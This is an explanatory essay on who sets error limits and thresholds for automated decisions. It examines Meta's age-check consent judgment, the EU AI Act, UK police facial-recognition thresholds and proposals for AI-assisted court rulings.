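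A better test is to slip files with known answers into the reviewers' pile, including files from honest claimants whose records look suspicious, and make sure nobody acts on the results for those claimants. If reviewers clear 90 of 100 such honest files, their true clearance rate is probably between 83% and 94%. That is above the 79% the benefit agency needs, so it could move from Setting C to Setting B, provided its reviewers also continue to flag about 95% of the fraudulent files. If they clear only 60 of the honest files, the agency should stay at Setting C and find out why they clear so few.

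## Who has set numerical limits on errors, and by what process?

An agency that tests its own reviewers also sets the standard they have to meet. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, must instead meet error limits that it negotiated with US states. The states had taken Meta to trial over harm to young users, and they settled before the trial finished. On 26 August 2026, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, a federal judge in California, signed a consent judgment, which is a court order whose terms the parties have agreed on. According to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026), the parties had asked for it earlier that day, so outsiders had no time to comment on the figures.

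The judgment covers Washington, D.C., four territories, and every state except Florida, New Mexico and Texas. Within a year, Meta must check the age of each user there instead of trusting the date of birth they enter. Children under 13 lose their accounts. Users aged 13 to 17 get restricted accounts, with a limit of two hours a day and no access from midnight to 6 a.m. except for messaging.

### What the judgment limits

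Meta's settlement with 52 attorneys general caps the share of minors whom an age-check method passes as adults (EFF, 2026). Meta may buy age checks from other companies or develop its own. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, quotes the relevant clauses at length in its criticism of the settlement.

| | Ages 13–15 | Ages 16–17 |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party methods, within one year | 3% | 10% |
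| Meta's own methods, within one year | 7% | 14% |
| Meta's own methods, within two years | 5% | 10% |

(EFF's summary gives 3% for both kinds of method at ages 13–15, but the clause it quotes has 5% for Meta's own.)

The judgment describes these errors as false positives because it treats "adult" as the positive result. In the terms used for the benefit agency, they are false negatives, because the system missed people who should have had a restricted account.

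The caps are looser than they look because they don't count minors who cheat, for example by holding an adult's photograph up to the camera, and because they apply to each method separately. If Meta used two independent methods that each passed 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds, and accepted anyone who passed either, 19% would get through. If it required people to pass both, 1% would. Letting users retry a method also raises the share who get through, which is presumably why Meta must limit how often a user can try. Meta can't avoid the stricter caps on third-party methods by building its own version of a commercial one, because those caps also apply to any method it builds that works in the same way.

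No cap applies to the opposite error, treating an adult as a minor, so a method that classed every user as a minor would score 0% in every cell of the table.

Meta would never do that, but the caps could still push many young adults into teenage accounts. Suppose software estimates ages from faces, with errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three years. To pass only 10% of people who are exactly 17, Meta would have to require an estimated age of nearly 21. It would then treat as minors 83% of people who had just turned 18, 48% of 21-year-olds and 8% of 25-year-olds. Those people would need a second check, such as an identity document, which has its own risks. Citizen Digital's *Meta's teen safety deal runs into an unsolved problem* mentions a breach at an age-verification company that may have exposed the government IDs of 70,000 users of the chat service Discord.

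The settlement gives these adults an appeal instead of a cap on errors. Meta has to make the appeal easy to find, decide it "in a timely manner" and give the basis for the decision, but the clause sets no deadline. EFF complains that the settlement shows little concern for these adults.

There is a reasonable case for treating the two errors differently. An adult wrongly placed in a teenage account will notice and can appeal, whereas a 14-year-old who has passed as an adult has no wish to correct the mistake. Appeals therefore can't control misses, so something else has to. Meta also has a commercial reason to avoid restricting adults, because it earns less from someone who can use its apps for only two hours a day. These reasons don't explain why the states set no upper limit, even a generous one, on errors affecting adults, to guard against a method that fails badly on one group of them.

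More broadly, EFF objects that the checks burden everyone, including people Meta classifies correctly, because they make it harder to use the apps privately or anonymously. Error rates don't measure that burden. New users who haven't gone through a check within 14 days get a teenage account whatever age they state, and EFF thinks Meta will probably treat existing users the same way. A 50-year-old who refuses the check on principle could therefore get a teenager's restrictions even though no classifier made a mistake.

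### Testing and suspicion

Meta must test its methods every year. *With time limits and stronger age checks, Meta's new rules for kids* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that outside auditors will regularly check how well they work. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, told Ortutay that this part of the settlement was "reasonably good" because it has measurement, independent testing and goals. He had testified at the trial that Meta previously had no goals or metrics for finding users under 13.

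A test against these caps can be fairly small. To be 95% sure that a method meets the 3% cap, an auditor could test 1,000 children aged 13 to 15 and check that no more than about 20 passed as adults. The result depends heavily on the mix of ages, though. A method that passed 1% of 13-year-olds, 2% of 14-year-olds and 6% of 15-year-olds would average 3% on equal numbers of each. If half the sample were 13 and a fifth were 15, the same method would average 2.3%.

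After users pass the age check, Meta still has to monitor their accounts and require another check from anyone who has probably cheated. A user whom Meta suspects of being 13 to 17 may decline this check, but then gets a teenage account. Under the judgment, Meta in effect treats its suspicion as correct unless the user disproves it. A user suspected of being under 13 would presumably lose the account by declining, because Meta does not allow children that young on its platforms. Ortutay adds that when Meta removes a child for being under 13, it will also check the ages of the child's friends.

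The monitoring clause applies when a user is "likely" to be younger than the earlier check found. A lawyer might read "likely" as more probable than not, but Meta's software will need a numerical threshold, and the clause lets Meta choose it. The judgment also uses "likely" both when the user may have to repeat a check and when the user may lose the account, although losing the account calls for stronger evidence.

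### Can anyone work out a cost ratio from the caps?

The cap for 16- and 17-year-olds is about three times the cap for 13- to 15-year-olds. The states may well think that passing a younger child as an adult is worse, but the caps don't show how much worse, because 17-year-olds are also much harder to tell from adults and the higher cap could simply reflect what software can do.

The caps on Meta's own methods make that explanation more likely. A 14-year-old who passes as an adult sees the same things whichever company's software made the mistake. Yet in the first year, Meta's methods are allowed to miss up to 7% of children that age, and third-party methods only 3%. Harm to children can't explain the difference, so the negotiators must have considered feasibility or something else that Meta wanted.

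Even a cap based only on harm would not determine how much weight to give one type of error relative to the other. For ages 16–17, the cap on Meta's own methods falls from 14% to 10% after the first year. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 users are that age and the rest are adults. If Meta meets the new cap by tightening its threshold, it correctly restricts 40 more minors. The table shows how many more adults it might wrongly restrict.

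| | More minors restricted | More adults restricted | The change is worthwhile if a miss is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor method (4% more of the adults) | 40 | 360 | 9 times as bad as a wrong restriction |
| Good method (about 0.4% more) | 40 | 40 | as bad as a wrong restriction |
| Poor method, half as many minors | 20 | 380 | 19 times as bad as a wrong restriction |

The same cap is consistent with all three ratios, and with others. If Meta met it by training a better model, without wrongly restricting more people, even someone who hardly cared about misses would approve. To infer a ratio from the cap, one would need to know how many minors use the apps and how many adults Meta restricts at each threshold, and assume that the negotiators knew this and chose accordingly. Both sides in a settlement also weigh what they might lose by continuing the trial, which has nothing to do with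 how errors affect teenagers or adults.

### Laws that require accuracy without a number

A numerical limit like Meta's is unusual. New Mexico, which stayed out of the settlement, won a separate court order requiring Meta to check a user's age when its systems flag the account as possibly belonging to a child under 13. AVPA, the trade association for age-check vendors, points out that the court set no accuracy standard, audit or minimum detection rate, and that Meta controls the threshold for flagging accounts. If Meta sets the threshold high to avoid bothering older users, it will miss many children. AVPA's members would gain from stricter orders, but its reading of this one appears correct.

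The European Union's AI Act sets a more general standard. High-risk systems, which include many that help decide about jobs, credit, public benefits and policing, must reach "an appropriate level of accuracy". The provider must declare that level, and the metrics used to measure it, in the system's instructions. It must also test the system against metrics and probability thresholds that it chose in advance to suit the system's purpose. According to The National Law Review, an amendment in force since July 2026 has postponed these duties to December 2027, or to August 2028 for systems built into products covered by other EU safety laws.

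The provider therefore picks the number but has to show it to buyers. The number's usefulness to them depends on which measure the provider picks. In the invented benefit agency, a provider could truthfully declare about 99% accuracy for each of Settings A, B and C, although Setting A wrongly flags a hundred times as many honest people as Setting C.

Age checks in Europe are also held to a standard without numbers. Biometric Update's *How to regulate a behemoth* quotes the European Commission's view that they must be "accurate, reliable, robust, non-intrusive, and non-discriminatory". The Commission has told Meta that its measures to keep out children under 13 fall short. It could judge this without a numerical limit because users could still get in by typing a false date of birth. Software that missed 6% of children would be much harder to judge without such a limit.

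California's privacy agency adopted rules in 2025 for software that replaces or largely replaces human judgement in decisions about jobs, lending, housing, education and health care. Businesses that use it must comply from January 2027. They usually have to let people opt out, or else offer an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. An employer can also refuse the opt-out in hiring if the software works for the employer's purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate, but the rules set no figure for how often it has to work.

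Leaving the number out of a general law makes sense because no single error rate would suit a cancer scan, a loan application and a search for a missing child, and the right rate for each will change as the software does. But without a number, an operator may not learn whether its system was accurate enough until a regulator or court has ruled on it, and by then the system may have wronged many people.

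### Thresholds that the police choose

British police forces have set their own thresholds for live facial recognition. At least seven forces in England and Wales were using it when PoliticsHome published *Home Office Not Monitoring How Police Use Live Facial Recognition*, shortly before a government consultation in December 2025. Most used software that the National Physical Laboratory had tested, and set the threshold at 0.64 to avoid racial and other biases. Suffolk and Essex used different software at 0.55, which they said followed tests by the University of Cambridge. Scores from different software aren't comparable, so 0.55 isn't necessarily the looser setting. A Home Office source told PoliticsHome that the government kept no record of the settings because the forces publish them on their websites.

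Suffolk's policy allows the authorising officer to go below 0.55 if there is a case for it. The force gives the example of officers looking for suspects nearby immediately after a terrorist attack.

The cost formula supports this only if the harm from a miss has grown more than the harm from a false positive, and both are far greater than usual during a hunt for a bomber. A bomber who walks past the camera unrecognised may kill more people, but police may also kill someone they wrongly take for the bomber. In July 2005, the day after four men had tried to bomb London's transport system, police mistook Jean Charles de Menezes for one of them and shot him dead. No software was involved, but officers who get an alert for a suspected bomber would be in much the same state of mind. A senior officer in the middle of a manhunt is not well placed to judge calmly which harm has grown more.

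Suffolk could avoid most of the extra risk from a lower threshold by also shortening the watchlist. The laboratory estimated one wrong alert per 6,000 passers-by for a list of 10,000 photographs. With only five suspects on the list, the rate would be one in 12 million. Even if a lower threshold made errors a thousand times as common, it would be one in 12,000. Suffolk's software may behave differently. The force could set the length of the list in advance, along with how low the threshold may go and for how many hours.

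*UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement* (McConvey, 2026) reports that UK Immigration Enforcement's rules for its cameras also include accuracy thresholds. Most of the laws above contain no such thresholds, but Immigration Enforcement sets the ones it has to meet.

### Who will set the British standard?

The UK government plans to replace this patchwork with a law. In December 2025 the Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* proposed an oversight body that would be "empowered to set standards", investigate misuse and enforce compliance. The government's response on 4 November 2026 reduced the body's role in choosing the standards. The Home Office now says the body "will advise on standards". The government will write a legal code of practice that all forces must follow, and will consult the body about it.

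Once the code exists, the watchdog would still monitor compliance and enforce standards, and in extreme cases it could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology, according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026). Independent testers would have to examine systems for bias by age, gender and race. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) adds that the response calls for systems to be properly evaluated, based on sound science and kept under review. The announcement contains no maximum error rate or maximum gap between groups.

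The plan also does not settle who would choose a numerical limit. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who currently oversees police use of biometrics, welcomed the plan. But in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asked, among other questions, who will determine whether each technology is effective and acceptable, and how national technical standards will emerge. Webster has watched recent deployments and found that practice differs between forces.

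The change from setting standards to advising on them matters because the Home Office has a stake in where the limits are set. It is paying to triple the number of live face matching vans, it bought the new software for searching custody photographs, and it has already described that software as "without bias". A minister who wrote a strict limit into the code might have to take the department's own purchases out of use. But ministers, unlike an appointed watchdog, answer to Parliament for both crime and wrongful stops. The government could keep the final decision and still publish the watchdog's advice, so anyone could see when ministers had chosen a looser limit and ask them why.

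### Turning a prediction into a ruling

Judges may also have to choose thresholds. Several countries have considered using AI to help clear backlogs of civil cases. In *Problems with Probability*, Casey and Niblett ask how a judge should turn a predicted probability into a ruling. Both are law professors, and Niblett co-founded a company that sells legal predictions.

They imagine a cyclist who is hurt while swerving to avoid a car and sues a delivery company for $1 million. Software reads a blurred picture of the number plate and gives an 80% probability that the car belonged to one of the company's drivers. Casey and Niblett would have the judge treat that as proven, because 80% is above the 50% that civil cases require. Either the driver was there or not, and going with the likelier answer produces the fewest mistakes. They compare it to guessing the colours of balls from an urn with 80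 black and 20 white. Someone who always guesses black gets 20 wrong, while someone who guesses black 80 times and white 20 times should expect to get 32 wrong. (Casey and Niblett give 28, but they add up the correct guesses wrongly.)

Now suppose everyone agrees who was driving, but the parties dispute whether the driver was an employee. If so, the company has to pay. Software trained on earlier rulings gives an 80% probability that a court would say yes. Casey and Niblett reject the 50% rule here. By that prediction, courts would find for the cyclist in about 80 of 100 such cases. Under the 50% rule, cyclists would win all 100, so using the software this way would change the law while seeming only to predict it.

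Most civil cases settle, and the rule would change the settlements too. Today, if the cyclist had an 80% chance of winning $1 million, she and the company would probably settle for around $800,000. Under the rule, they would settle for close to the full million, because both would know that 80% meant certain victory. Claimants with 49% and 51% chances would settle for similar amounts today, but under the rule the first would get nothing and the second would get everything. Two models can easily differ by two points on the same case, so the parties would fight over which model the court should use.

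Casey and Niblett discuss three alternatives:

- The court could award 80% of the damages. Settlements would stay about the same, but a company with a 5% chance of losing would always have to pay something.
- It could hold the company liable in 80 of every 100 such cases, chosen at random. That also preserves settlements, but identical claimants would win or lose by lottery.
- It could use the software only for easy cases, for example those below 5% or above 95%, and leave the rest to judges. Some of the easy cases would still come out differently from how a judge would have decided them, and a court under pressure to save time would be tempted to widen the limits.

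Casey and Niblett think each option has serious drawbacks and don't choose between them. The third seems the least bad, since it changes the fewest results and the losing side in a doubtful case still gets a judge.

Casey and Niblett's objection to the 50% rule depends on why courts split 80 to 20. If the 20 cases differed in ways the software did not record, the rule would give those defendants the wrong result. If the courts split only because some judges are friendlier to claimants than others, it is less clear what would be lost by treating all 100 alike. Casey and Niblett accept that either explanation could be true. A court could try to find out by giving the same files to several judges.

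A benefit agency might train a classifier on caseworkers' past refusals and refuse every claim that scores above 50%. It would then refuse every claim that 60% of caseworkers would have refused. The agency might report a low error rate, but that rate would measure agreement with caseworkers, not how many eligible people the agency had turned away.

### Who has the knowledge, and who has an interest?

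Legislators, regulators, courts, vendors and operators have all set limits or thresholds, or declined to, and each is badly placed in some way.

| | What they know | Whom they answer to | What they stand to gain or lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislators | Little about the software | Voters | Blame for errors that make the news |
| Regulators | Test results from many operators, if they can demand them | Ministers and courts | Future budgets and good relations with ministers |
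| Courts | What the parties choose to show them | Higher courts | Usually nothing |
| Vendors | The software, but not the people it will screen | Customers | Sales |
| Operators | The people they screen and what happens to them | Varies widely | Whichever error costs them more |

Operators usually know most of what the cost formula requires, including the base rate and what a wrong flag leads to. But one type of error affects them much more than the other. Police forces notice lost leads, and after they complained, police chiefs took only a month to reverse the threshold that had made searches less biased. A company like Meta may have more reason to avoid wrong flags, since it loses revenue when it wrongly restricts an adult but not when it misses a child.

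Vendors influence the error limit even when a law leaves it to someone else, because operators tend to keep a system's default setting. AVPA, the trade body for age-check vendors, holds views on age checks that fit its members' interests. For example, Iain Corby, who runs it, called the Meta settlement "the most significant intervention in children's online safety we have seen". Those interests would be a reason not to let vendors write the tests, but they are no reason to reject AVPA's call for accuracy standards and audits, which would expose its members' failures as well as Meta's.

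Courts have the least stake in the result, but they decide on the evidence the parties bring, usually after the harm has occurred. In a consent judgment such as the Meta judgment, the parties work out the caps, and the court's approval mainly makes their agreement enforceable.

A legislature has the best claim to decide how much worse one kind of error is than another, because people disagree about that and can vote its members out. It is much less suited to setting a maximum error rate. If Parliament had based a limit on the live cameras of some years ago, which wrongly flagged about one person in 1,000, the limit would now be too loose to be useful, and Parliament would have to vote again to change it.

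Regulators can change a numerical limit more quickly. American federal workplace drug tests used to count a urine sample as positive for opiates at 300 nanograms per millilitre. People who had eaten poppy seeds or taken prescribed medicine could reach that level, so in 1998 the health department raised the cut-off to 2,000. It could do so because laboratories had traced the positive results to their sources. A regulator of face matching would need similar records from the police, including whom officers stopped by mistake.

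The process that set the Meta caps had some of these strengths. The attorneys general are public officials, most of them elected, and Meta knows its own systems. But the case was about harm to minors, and neither side was mainly representing people like a young-looking 19-year-old who is mistaken for a minor. That person can appeal, but the appeal goes to Meta, which made the mistake.
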